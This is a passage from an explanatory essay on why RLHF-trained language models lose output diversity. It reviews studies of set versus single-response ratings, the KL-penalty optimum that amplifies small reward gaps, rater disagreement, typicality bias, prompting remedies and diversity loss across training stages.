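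In the other three rows, the more diverse version also won on appeal, but not necessarily because it was more diverse. Ordinary reward training had left visible flaws in the images, such as odd spots of light, so the individual pictures may have been worse. People were also asked to judge how the images looked, not how useful the set would be, so someone could choose a set of nearly identical, beautiful portraits and still be annoyed to receive it.

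### Recommendation lists

Research on whole lists goes back furthest in the field of recommender systems, which suggest books, films or products. A system that predicts each item's appeal separately can easily produce a monotonous list. In *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005), one of the researchers complains of being recommended only books by Tolkien.

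Their remedy was to reorder the suggestions. It starts with the 50 books that the system predicts a person will like most, and keeps the top one. It then fills the other nine places one at a time, always taking the book with the lowest value of

(1 − Θ) × relevance rank + Θ × dissimilarity rank

A book's relevance rank is its position when the candidates are sorted by how much the user is predicted to like them. Its dissimilarity rank is its position when they are sorted by how little they resemble the books already on the list, based on Amazon's subject categories. At Θ = 0 the list is unchanged, and higher values of Θ give more weight to variety.

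Ziegler and colleagues tested this on 2,125 members of BookCrossing, a website for exchanging books. Each member saw one list of ten books, rated each book, and said how broadly the list covered their interests and how good it was overall. The lists came from two standard methods, an item-based one that recommends books similar to those a person has liked and a user-based one that recommends books that similar people have liked.

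As Θ rose, the average rating of the individual books generally fell. But satisfaction with the item-based lists rose at first and peaked at Θ = 0.4, when no more than three of the ten books had changed on average. At Θ = 0.9, satisfaction was lower than at the start. Raising Θ had no measurable effect on satisfaction with the user-based lists, which changed less for the same value of Θ.

So a list can improve as a whole while the books on it get slightly worse. The evidence for this is not strong, because the rise and fall in satisfaction was significant only at the 10% level. The book ratings also used an odd scale, on which a book the member had already read counted as 5 and the best rating for an unread book was 4. If the more varied lists contained fewer books that members had read, that alone would have lowered the average rating.

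Ziegler and colleagues also found that a member's satisfaction with a list depended on both how broad it seemed and how much they liked the individual books. Together these explained about 30% of the variation in satisfaction. But members rated breadth and overall value in the same survey, so someone pleased with the list may have rated both higher.

Later studies mostly had similar results. The textbook chapter *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes experiments in which people noticed differences in diversity between lists and were sometimes more satisfied with the more diverse ones. In a study of film recommendations, however, too many unfamiliar titles made people less satisfied. More varied lists often contain more unfamiliar items, so a designer who wants variety may have to limit how many of those items appear.

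A more recent test compared people's ratings of whole sets with their ratings of the individual items. Sharma, Harper and Karypis (2019), in *Learning from Sets of Items in Recommender Systems*, showed 854 users of the film website MovieLens sets of five films, chosen at random from those they had already rated. The users rated 29,516 sets in total, giving each a single score from 0.5 to 5 stars.

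The sets averaged 3.44 stars and the films in them 3.50. Most set scores were within half a star of the average for the five films. Larger gaps were more common when a user had liked some of the films much more than others. Some users consistently scored sets below the average of their films, as if the worst film counted most, and others scored them above it. But the mixture of genres had no detectable effect on whether a set scored higher or lower than its films.

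The two tasks differed in ways that could explain why these results seem to contradict the BookCrossing study. Films drawn at random from everything a person has rated are rarely near-copies of each other, so the MovieLens users had little repetition to object to. They were also looking back at films they had, in most cases, rated years earlier, and had no decision to make. BookCrossing members were looking at suggestions for what to read next, and a list of ten books by Tolkien gives a reader very little choice.

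If raters average over sets of model responses, as the MovieLens users did with films, asking for set judgments won't do much about repetition. They would give five copies of the coffee joke the same score as five different jokes of equal quality, and adding a sixth joke that was good but slightly weaker would lower the score. Raters might respond differently if they were told what the set was for, as they were in the image and story studies, but nobody seems to have compared instructions with and without that explanation.

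### AI judges of sets

AI judges would make set judgments much cheaper, but at least one widely used model had trouble comparing sets. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. The sentences in both sets had to include the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". GPT-4o chose the second set 87.0% of the time. They had randomized the order of the sets, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the second about half the time.

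Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o score each set from 1 to 5 instead. They gave it eight pairs of sets that people had already scored, as examples, then repeated each judgment five times and averaged the results. On 70 pairs of well-written sets, a human annotator chose the higher-scoring set 80.6% of the time on average. The match could hardly have been much closer, because the five annotators agreed with one another only moderately (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

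The examples and the repetition could also have helped, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from scoring rather than comparing. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may not have the same fault. Anyone who uses an AI judge to compare sets can easily check for it by presenting every pair in both orders.

The AI judge in this study assessed only diversity, with instructions not to count nonsense as variety. This was a sensible precaution, because the 12 diversity formulas tested by Zhang and colleagues gave higher scores, on average, to sets of nonsensical or scrambled sentences than to sets of good ones. An AI judge that can recognise diversity may still be poor at predicting which set a person would prefer, and this study did not test that.

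### The missing experiment

No known experiment has randomly assigned raters to judge the same responses singly, in pairs or in sets, and then trained a reward model on each kind of judgment. So nobody has measured how much difference set judgments would make to a trained language model.

The closest studies each cover part of the question. Bansal and colleagues trained separate reward models on ratings and on comparisons, but they used an AI judge's labels and did not include sets. Sharma and colleagues had the same people judge items and sets, but the items were films, there were no pairwise choices, and everyone rated the films first. They also trained models on the set scores, mainly to estimate how much a user liked each film. This treats a set score as an imprecise measure of five separate opinions and ignores any information it might contain about how the films go together. In the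 BookCrossing study, members rated the books and the list in a single survey, so either rating could have influenced the other.

Another problem is that the story, image and description studies compared sets from different systems or methods, so the responses in the more varied set usually differed in quality too. A fair test needs sets that differ only in how repetitive they are.

Researchers already know how to make repetitive sets. Tevet and Berant had people reword a single response, and Zhang and colleagues replaced some sentences in a good set with paraphrases of the others. Both teams asked only about diversity. If they had also asked people which set they would rather receive, we could tell whether repetition makes a set less valuable when every response in it is equally good. The question would need two versions, one in which a single user receives the whole set and one in which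 each response goes to a different person.

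## Why does a reward for single responses favour repetition?

Even if someone ran that experiment and found that raters value variety, a standard reward model could not represent that preference. It scores each response separately, as r(x, y), so the value of a set is just the sum of its members' scores.

Suppose raters bracket broadly and score pairs of jokes as sets. They give one point to two copies of the coffee joke, one point to two copies of a chicken joke, and two points to one of each. A reward that scores each joke separately and adds the scores must give each joke half a point to match the repeated pairs, but then the mixed pair gets one point instead of two. Other scores don't help, because the mixed pair's total is always halfway between the totals of the two repeated pairs, so it can't exceed both. Adding single scores therefore loses the raters' preference for variety, however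 clearly they express it.

If raters marked down a joke because they had seen it too often, training would mostly shift the model to repeating the next favourite. The lower score would also apply to people who have never heard the joke.

### Two answers and two draws

How much this matters depends on what a repeat is worth. Suppose a model answers the same prompt twice, each time independently giving answer A, worth 10, with probability p, and otherwise answer B, worth 9.

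If a repeat is worth as much as the first copy, the two answers together are worth 2 × (10p + 9(1 − p)) = 18 + 2p on average, so the model should always give A, for a total of 20. A reward for single responses always counts a repeat as much as the first copy.

If a repeat is worth nothing, two As are worth 10, two Bs are worth 9, and one of each is worth 19. The average value is

10p² + 9(1 − p)² + 19 × 2p(1 − p) = 9 + 20p − 19p²

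which is highest when p is 20/38, or about 0.53. The expected value is then about 14.3, compared with 10 for always giving A.

Between these extremes, if a repeat keeps a fraction k of its value, the best p is (20 − 18k) / (38(1 − k)), up to a maximum of 1.

| Value a repeat keeps | Best probability of A | Expected value with that probability | Expected value of always giving A |
|---|---|---|---|
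| 0% | 0.53 | 14.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 16.7 | 15 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 18.3 | 18 |
| 90% | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 100% | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Always giving A is best once a repeat keeps at least 90% of its value, because a second A is then worth at least 9, the value of a fresh B. The standard reward therefore doesn't need to account for repeats that go to different people, but when one person receives both answers, always giving A can deliver almost a third less value than the best mixture.

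Even the best mixture is worth much less than 19, the value of one A and one B. Two independent draws with probability 0.53 give the same answer about half the time, so randomizing works much less well than planning both answers together.

### What the KL penalty aims for

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a fully trained model would give only the highest-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this collapse as unavoidable. It would happen even if the highest score were only slightly above the next. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that 51% of raters prefer to its rival. The model would always give the preferred response because its score is slightly higher.

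The KL penalty changes this, and a short derivation gives the exact result. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where Σ means a sum over all possible responses. Because r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), the two terms combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

The quantity π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, turns it into a distribution:

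π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now −β × KL(π, π*) + β log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*. The best distribution is therefore π*, which is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this well-known result to argue that people have misunderstood why models collapse. Training moves the model towards a target distribution, π*, which is concentrated on a few responses under common settings. A better learning algorithm, more data or more computing power would only bring the model closer to that target.

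To see how concentrated the target is, divide the probability of one response by that of another. Z cancels, leaving

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The final odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap in scores.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because any response that the reference model could write keeps some probability. That is correct if collapse means that a response becomes impossible. But a response can remain possible and still be too rare to add variety, since someone who asks for ten jokes will almost certainly not see one that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

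### Exact ties

If two responses have the same score, the factor is exp(0) = 1, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. If the reference model tells the coffee joke three times as often as an equally good chicken joke, so does the best trained model, whatever the value of β. Judging responses one at a time therefore does not by itself change the variety among tied responses, and a good joke that the reference model rarely tells stays rare compared with equally good jokes.

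GX-Chen and colleagues tested what happens when two answers earn the same reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave the same number every time. In most cases that number was 1, which the original model already favoured.

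The formula can't fully explain this result. A strong preference for 1 in the original model could account for the runs that settled on 1, but not for any that settled on 2. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on what happens during training. In a simplified model of learning without a KL penalty, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

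p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.6 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The first has a product of 0.16 and the second 0.08, so the first pulls further ahead even though they are equally good.

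Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable even with a KL penalty. Under their formula, the policy doesn't change if every response earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model's odds, which is why the optimum preserves them. But when β is small the pull is weak, and training may stop long before it has had much effect.

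In one of their experiments, a model moved around a grid with four equally rewarding regions. After training with GRPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the model went mostly to one of them, even with an added incentive to explore. The ideal solution preserves ties between equally rewarded options, but real training may not.

### Small differences

Near-ties matter more than exact ties, which are probably rare because a reward model's score is a decimal number and two different jokes will almost never get the same one.

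If 55% of raters prefer A to B and 45% prefer B, the Bradley–Terry gap between their scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.05, dividing the gap by β gives about 4, and exp(4) is about 55. If the reference model gave both responses equally often, the optimal trained model gives A about 55 times for every B. For any β, its odds of giving A rather than B are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

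| Raters' preference | Score gap | Odds when β = 0.1 | Odds when β = 0.05 | Odds when β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 23,000 to 1 |
| 80 to 20 | 1.39 | 1 million to 1 | 1 trillion to 1 | about 10³⁰ to 1 |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. It describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the formula implies that the model will choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

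These odds are for one pair of responses, but a model usually has many more to choose from. Suppose raters prefer one joke to each of a hundred others 55% of the time, and the reference model tells them all equally often. After training, that joke's share of the model's jokes rises from 1% to about 36% with β = 0.05, or to more than 99% with β = 0.02.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and developers often rescale scores before training. Developers also usually stop training before a model reaches the optimum, so the table shows what training moves towards, and a real model may be far from it.

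Increasing β reduces repetition, but it also weakens the model's preference for good responses over bad ones. In the example with two draws, the best mixture when repeats were worthless had odds of 10 to 9. If 10 and 9 were reward scores and the reference model gave both answers equally often, those odds would require a β of about 9.5. A worthless answer with the same reference probability would then appear about a third as often as A. Similarly, GX-Chen and colleagues found in simulations that a higher β spread the model more widely over good answers but also gave more probability to poor ones.

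The reference model complicates this further when it gives some good answers more often than others. In another of their simulations, one good answer had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1, but the reference model gave the first nearly seven times as often. The formula makes the two equally likely only when β is about 0.13. As it predicts, the simulated model favoured the first answer at 0.15 and the second at 0.10, so changing β mainly changed which of the two dominated.

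Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. This is a little misleading, since removing the penalty would make the collapse total, but they identify a real problem with how it is weighted. The penalty combines a term that rewards variety with a term that rewards text that is probable under the reference model, and β sets the weight of both. Raising β to get more variety therefore also ties the model more closely to the reference. Slocum and colleagues avoid this by giving each term its own weight.

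In theory, a large enough weight on variety makes the model's answers match the proportions of raters who prefer them, adjusted for the reference model. In practice, quality began to fall before Slocum and colleagues reached that weight. They suggest noise in the data may be one reason. If every rater wants the same thing and 20% of their verdicts are mistakes, amplifying an 80% majority to near certainty corrects the mistakes. But if a fifth of people want something else, the same amplification nearly eliminates the answers they prefer. A reward model that learns only from majority verdicts can't distinguish these cases.

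### When raters are divided

Much of the disagreement between raters is over taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. People preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs where all preferences were slight. In a sample of these pairs, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as level of detail or an ambiguous prompt, and relatively few came from mistakes.

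Zhang and colleagues then trained two versions of a Bradley–Terry reward model on each dataset, one using only the majority's choice for each pair and the other using every individual verdict. The table shows, for MultiPref, the average probability that each version gave to the response it scored higher. If a model tracked opinion well, this probability would be lower for pairs on which raters disagreed.

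| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most people called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| People disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| People strongly preferred opposite responses | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The reward models were as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed, and slightly more so when the disagreement was strong. Training on every verdict lowered their confidence on all pairs but didn't help them distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were a little less decisive about divided pairs (0.722, versus 0.751 for agreed pairs, when trained on majority choices). An AI judge had the same weakness on MultiPref, where it named a winner in about 74% of divided pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

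Later work with many more people per item supports this. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used open-ended requests and collected 25 independent judgments for each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed, even though the responses were of similar overall quality.

An overconfident reward model adds to the amplification in the last step of training. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary reward model that gives "Fall" roughly a 70% chance of beating "Autumn" as an answer to a question about the best season, though people would presumably have no consistent preference between them. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, a 70% score would lead the optimal trained model to use "Fall" almost 5,000 times as often as "Autumn".

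Padmakumar and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence by estimating how much people would disagree. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times, then calculated a margin, m, which is 1 if all ten verdicts agree and 0 if they split evenly. The reward model then minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

so it needs a wide gap between the scores only when the verdicts agree. To test it, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs.

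The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several acceptable answers, but barely changed on prompts with one correct answer. It fell on two of the six datasets. Each dataset contributed only 25 pairs, so some of these changes are probably noise. The approach also relies on repeated verdicts from one AI model to represent disagreement among people.

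Zhang and colleagues took another approach, training reward models to predict both the average score people would give a response and how widely their scores would vary. Ordinary reward models were slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs that divided raters. The new models scored between 0.58 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best of them predicted people's preferences about as accurately as the ordinary ones.

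Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to measure how much people disagree about a response. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can learn from the exact share of people who chose each response, but it can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap in scores. It therefore can't distinguish two responses that everyone finds almost equal from two that some people love and others hate. Adding a measure of spread doesn't fully solve the problem, because doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

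Fang and colleagues solve this with two fixed standards, or anchors, one low and one high. The model also learns whether each response clears each anchor. The percentages of people who would put a response above each anchor are enough to determine the average opinion and the standard deviation. For example, if 84% would put a response above the low anchor and 50% above the high one, the average opinion is at the high anchor and the standard deviation is about the distance between the two.

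In tests with a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, one version with anchors scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same shares. The version with anchors did slightly worse on a second benchmark, PPE-P, scoring 58.2% to the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. The anchors in these experiments came from other AI models, so they aren't direct evidence of how divided people are.

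Fang and colleagues also found that penalising responses with a wide spread of predicted opinion helped them select better ones. They measured quality with a separate reward model, which gives little evidence about variety. A system that avoids divisive responses might settle on whatever few people object to, so its output could become more uniform.

Other researchers are trying to predict opinion in more detail. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that can predict several clusters of opinion, and did so more often when human ratings were more divided. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to match the distribution of people's preferences. These methods may give developers a more accurate picture of disagreement, but they don't by themselves make a model's responses more varied. If training reduces the prediction to one number per response, it still pushes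 the model towards the response with the highest number.

### Changing the objective but not the ratings

Xiao and colleagues proved that the bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences exactly. If 55% of people prefer A, a perfectly accurate reward model gives A a lead of 0.20, and with β = 0.05, that lead still becomes odds of 55 to 1.

They also showed that setting β to 1, which avoids the amplification, isn't enough to match people's preferences. If raters are evenly split but the reference model gives A nine times as often as B, the trained model does the same. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from a Llama 2 model, the model often gave one a far higher probability than the other, possibly because the responses differed in length. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so it tends to shrink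 quickly as the response gets longer.

Their remedy replaces most of the KL penalty with a direct reward for variety, so that the best model gives each sensible response with probability proportional to exp(r). In tests on two models, this reduced the mismatch between the reward model's preferences and the language model's output by 29% and 41%, with the raters' judgments unchanged.

GX-Chen and colleagues also leave the judgments alone, but they adjust the rewards. Their method sets a threshold for a good response and chooses as an anchor the good response that the reference model finds most probable. Every other response y above the threshold then receives

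r(anchor) + β × (log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(y))

The bonus for a rare response exactly cancels its lower starting probability, so all the good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with this change gave both numbers about equally often.

The method ignores differences in quality above the threshold, and it treats two wordings of the same joke as different responses, so a joke with ten good wordings would get ten times the probability of a joke with one.

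To test the theory on creative requests, the researchers trained a small Qwen model with two ordinary algorithms and two versions of their own, then counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave.

| Training | Different answers | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.01 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| RLOO, another standard algorithm | 3.88 | 1.28 |
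| Adjusted rewards, usual KL penalty | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| Adjusted rewards, KL penalty reversed | 4.62 | 1.60 |

The adjusted rewards did better on both measures, but ordinary training had barely reduced the number of different answers. The number fell from 4.01 to 3.88, which is well within the margin of error of about 0.25 for each figure. Even if repeating one answer would maximise an objective, a particular training run can end far from that optimum.

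The additive value of a set, the preservation of ties and the exponent 1/β all follow from the objective and would hold for any raters. Raters influence which responses gain, and by how much, through the scores that go into the objective. If their preferences between equally good jokes were random, the winners would be arbitrary. But if they consistently preferred familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias, the reference model's most common responses would gain the most.

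## How much of mode collapse comes from the raters?

Researchers have proposed three main causes of mode collapse. Raters may prefer familiar text, in which case preference data rewards a model for being conventional. The training objective may turn slight preferences into near certainty, whatever the raters like. Or the model may lose its variety earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate a narrow range of example answers.

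| Proposed cause | When diversity should fall | Without human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer familiar text | Training on preference data | Little loss |
| The objective amplifies small differences | Preference training and reinforcement learning | Loss continues, even if a program checks the answers |
| Example answers cover a narrow range | Supervised fine-tuning | Loss continues |

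Measuring diversity after each training stage can show how much the example answers matter, but it can't separate the raters' effect from the objective's, because both occur during preference training. Raters can also influence the example answers, which developers often take from other models. If raters made those models conventional, the new model would learn the raters' taste from the examples before preference training began.

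### How strong is typicality bias?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues make the fullest case against the raters. They cite psychological research showing that people like what they have met before and find easily read statements more believable. They therefore model a rater's score as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well the response does its job, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, and α is how much raters reward that probability for its own sake. The noise term ε is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which one wins.

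The best model under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). The new term in r contributes π_ref raised to the power α/β, which gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a model that initially produced the coffee joke three times as often as an equally good chicken joke ends up producing it nine times as often.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has its own scores for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more probable response scored higher for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both far too large to be due to chance.

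A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time. The paper's text mentions an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, but its full results show that this is for a change of two standard deviations. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Improbable text can be clumsy or confusing, and a rater may mark it down for that rather than for being unfamiliar.

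Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often the preferred response was more probable under a base model. The ranges cover results from five such models.

| Dataset | Source of the verdicts | Preferred response was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
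| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8% to 61.7% |

The paper describes these rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest is only 1.6 points above, which could be noise in a sample of this size. The test also doesn't control for quality. The bias is probably real but mild, and it seems at least as strong in GPT-4's judgments as in people's.

The formula uses the log probability of a whole response, but the estimates of α use the average log probability per token (a word or word fragment), so for responses of T tokens the exponent is 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, leaving out T would give an exponent of 6.7 and turn odds of three to one into about 1,600 to one. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the exponent is about 1.3 and the odds are about four to one. Even with β = 0.02, the odds are only about 14 to one.

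A bias of this size could still push a model towards conventional writing. When β = 0.1 and two responses differ in typicality by one standard deviation, the bias multiplies the odds of the more typical one by about 33. But it does much less to explain why a model favors one coffee joke over others that are almost as familiar.

### Asking for five jokes instead of one

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, requires no training. The prompt asks for several responses and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most probable reply to any prompt, and that the most probable reply to this one is a varied list. Models given an ordinary prompt to name a US state kept answering California and Texas. When prompted for several states and their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that, averaged over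 ten trials, came close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

The table shows average diversity across the models tested, measured by how much their responses differed in meaning. A score of 100% would mean the responses had no similarity.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Five responses | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
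| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

The paper's headline gain, 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, is measured from the first row to the last. Asking for a plain list of five responses accounts for most of that gain: roughly 60% for stories, two thirds for poems and almost 90% for jokes.

People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) saw much the same pattern for jokes. The average rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with the plain list and 3.01 with probabilities added. For stories, the plain list barely changed the average (2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06. The paper's headline figure, a 25.7% improvement in human ratings, matches its result for poems alone. The improvement was about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

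*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

Models give more varied answers when asked for a plain list, much as people in the snack experiments chose more variety when they picked everything at once. The mechanism may be simpler here, since a model writing its third joke has the first two in its context. Either way, the result shows that trained models can still produce variety that single requests don't reveal. The same prompt could also help a model whose outputs had narrowed for some other reason, so this isn't evidence that raters caused the repetition.

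### Is typicality bias a form of narrow bracketing?

Single ratings would not distinguish a rater who simply prefers familiar text from one who brackets narrowly. The first would prefer familiar text in every format, including a set, while the second might approve a familiar joke each time only because they can't see the earlier copies.

The psychological findings behind typicality bias concern people reading a single text, so they don't depend on bracketing. But neither these findings nor the preference datasets show what happens when people can see repetition. The bias appears when raters score individual responses and when they choose between two summaries, but raters don't judge a repetitive set in either task. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters, so comparing their rates of bias wouldn't isolate the effect of the format.

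An experiment could test whether raters' bias toward conventional responses is a plain taste or depends on narrow bracketing. Raters would choose which of two equally good jokes, one conventional and one unusual, to add to a set. Half would see the jokes already in the set, several of them conventional, and half wouldn't. If both groups favoured the conventional joke equally, the bias would be a plain taste. If only the raters who couldn't see the set favoured it, the bias would depend on narrow bracketing.

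Set judgments might well reduce duplicates but leave the model's humour as conventional as before. Raters could reject a second copy of the coffee joke and still prefer a conventional joke on a new subject to a strange one.

### Different models, similar answers

If raters everywhere share a taste for familiar text, models from different companies should give similar answers, and Jiang and colleagues found that they do. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations, 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers paired at random across all requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped only a little, with 61% of pairs still above 0.8.

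Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed one large group about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

A shared human taste would produce this, but so would shared training data or models that learn from one another's output. Jiang and colleagues mention the last two possibilities but don't determine the cause.

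Their human judgments are more informative about the raters. Across 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 comparisons, people often disagreed about which of two responses was better, and the average ratings of the two were often close. Reward models and AI judges tracked those averages less closely when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed.

Some of that drop is inevitable, because nearly equal responses differ so little that chance variation in the ratings matters more. But the drop affects training the same way whether or not it is inevitable. If a reward model gives different scores to two responses that people like equally on average, the objective will amplify the difference. The resulting repetition comes from errors in the reward model and has little to do with the raters' taste.

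### Diversity after each stage

The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage. The Tulu 3 figures come from Zhang and colleagues' poem test, and the Olmo 3 figures from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After training on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
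| Olmo 3 Think, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |

All three models lost more diversity during fine-tuning than during preference training. In Tulu 3, though, fine-tuning removed about half of the diversity, and preference training removed about half of what remained.

The two Olmo models differ mainly in their data. Think learned from the reasoning of two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the lost diversity by learning from a broader mixture of sources, so preference training had more diversity to remove. Human raters can't have directly caused much of the loss during preference training. Olmo 3's preference training used pairs built by Delta Learning, which matches a stronger model's response with a weaker one's, and Instruct's also used pairs judged by GPT models.

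In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) ran Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests on two sizes each of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. After fine-tuning, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later training stages raised it only modestly.

The main contrary result comes from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), which attributes the loss to preference training. Liu asked factual questions ten times each and counted how often all ten answers fell into a single group. In the Zephyr family, this happened for 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference training. The measure detects only complete uniformity, so a model could lose much of its variety during fine-tuning without affecting it. The effect was also small, and in Tulu 3 the final figure was only 0.5%.

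Not all of this loss is harmful, because some of the base model's variety comes from mistakes. The Olmo 3 study repeated its measurements using only correct answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained for one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for prompts with strict formatting rules. In creative writing, which has no single correct answer, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

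Some Olmo 3 models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, without fine-tuning or preference pairs. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even without a KL penalty. This doesn't fit easily with Sinha and colleagues' view that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it. But these models also improved much less, and an AI judge rated their stories no higher than the base model's. In the ordinary Instruct model, reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems, where a program rather than a rater checked the answers. Maximising reward can therefore reduce a model's diversity without raters, at least on tasks with one correct answer.

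### Do AI judges pass on the bias?

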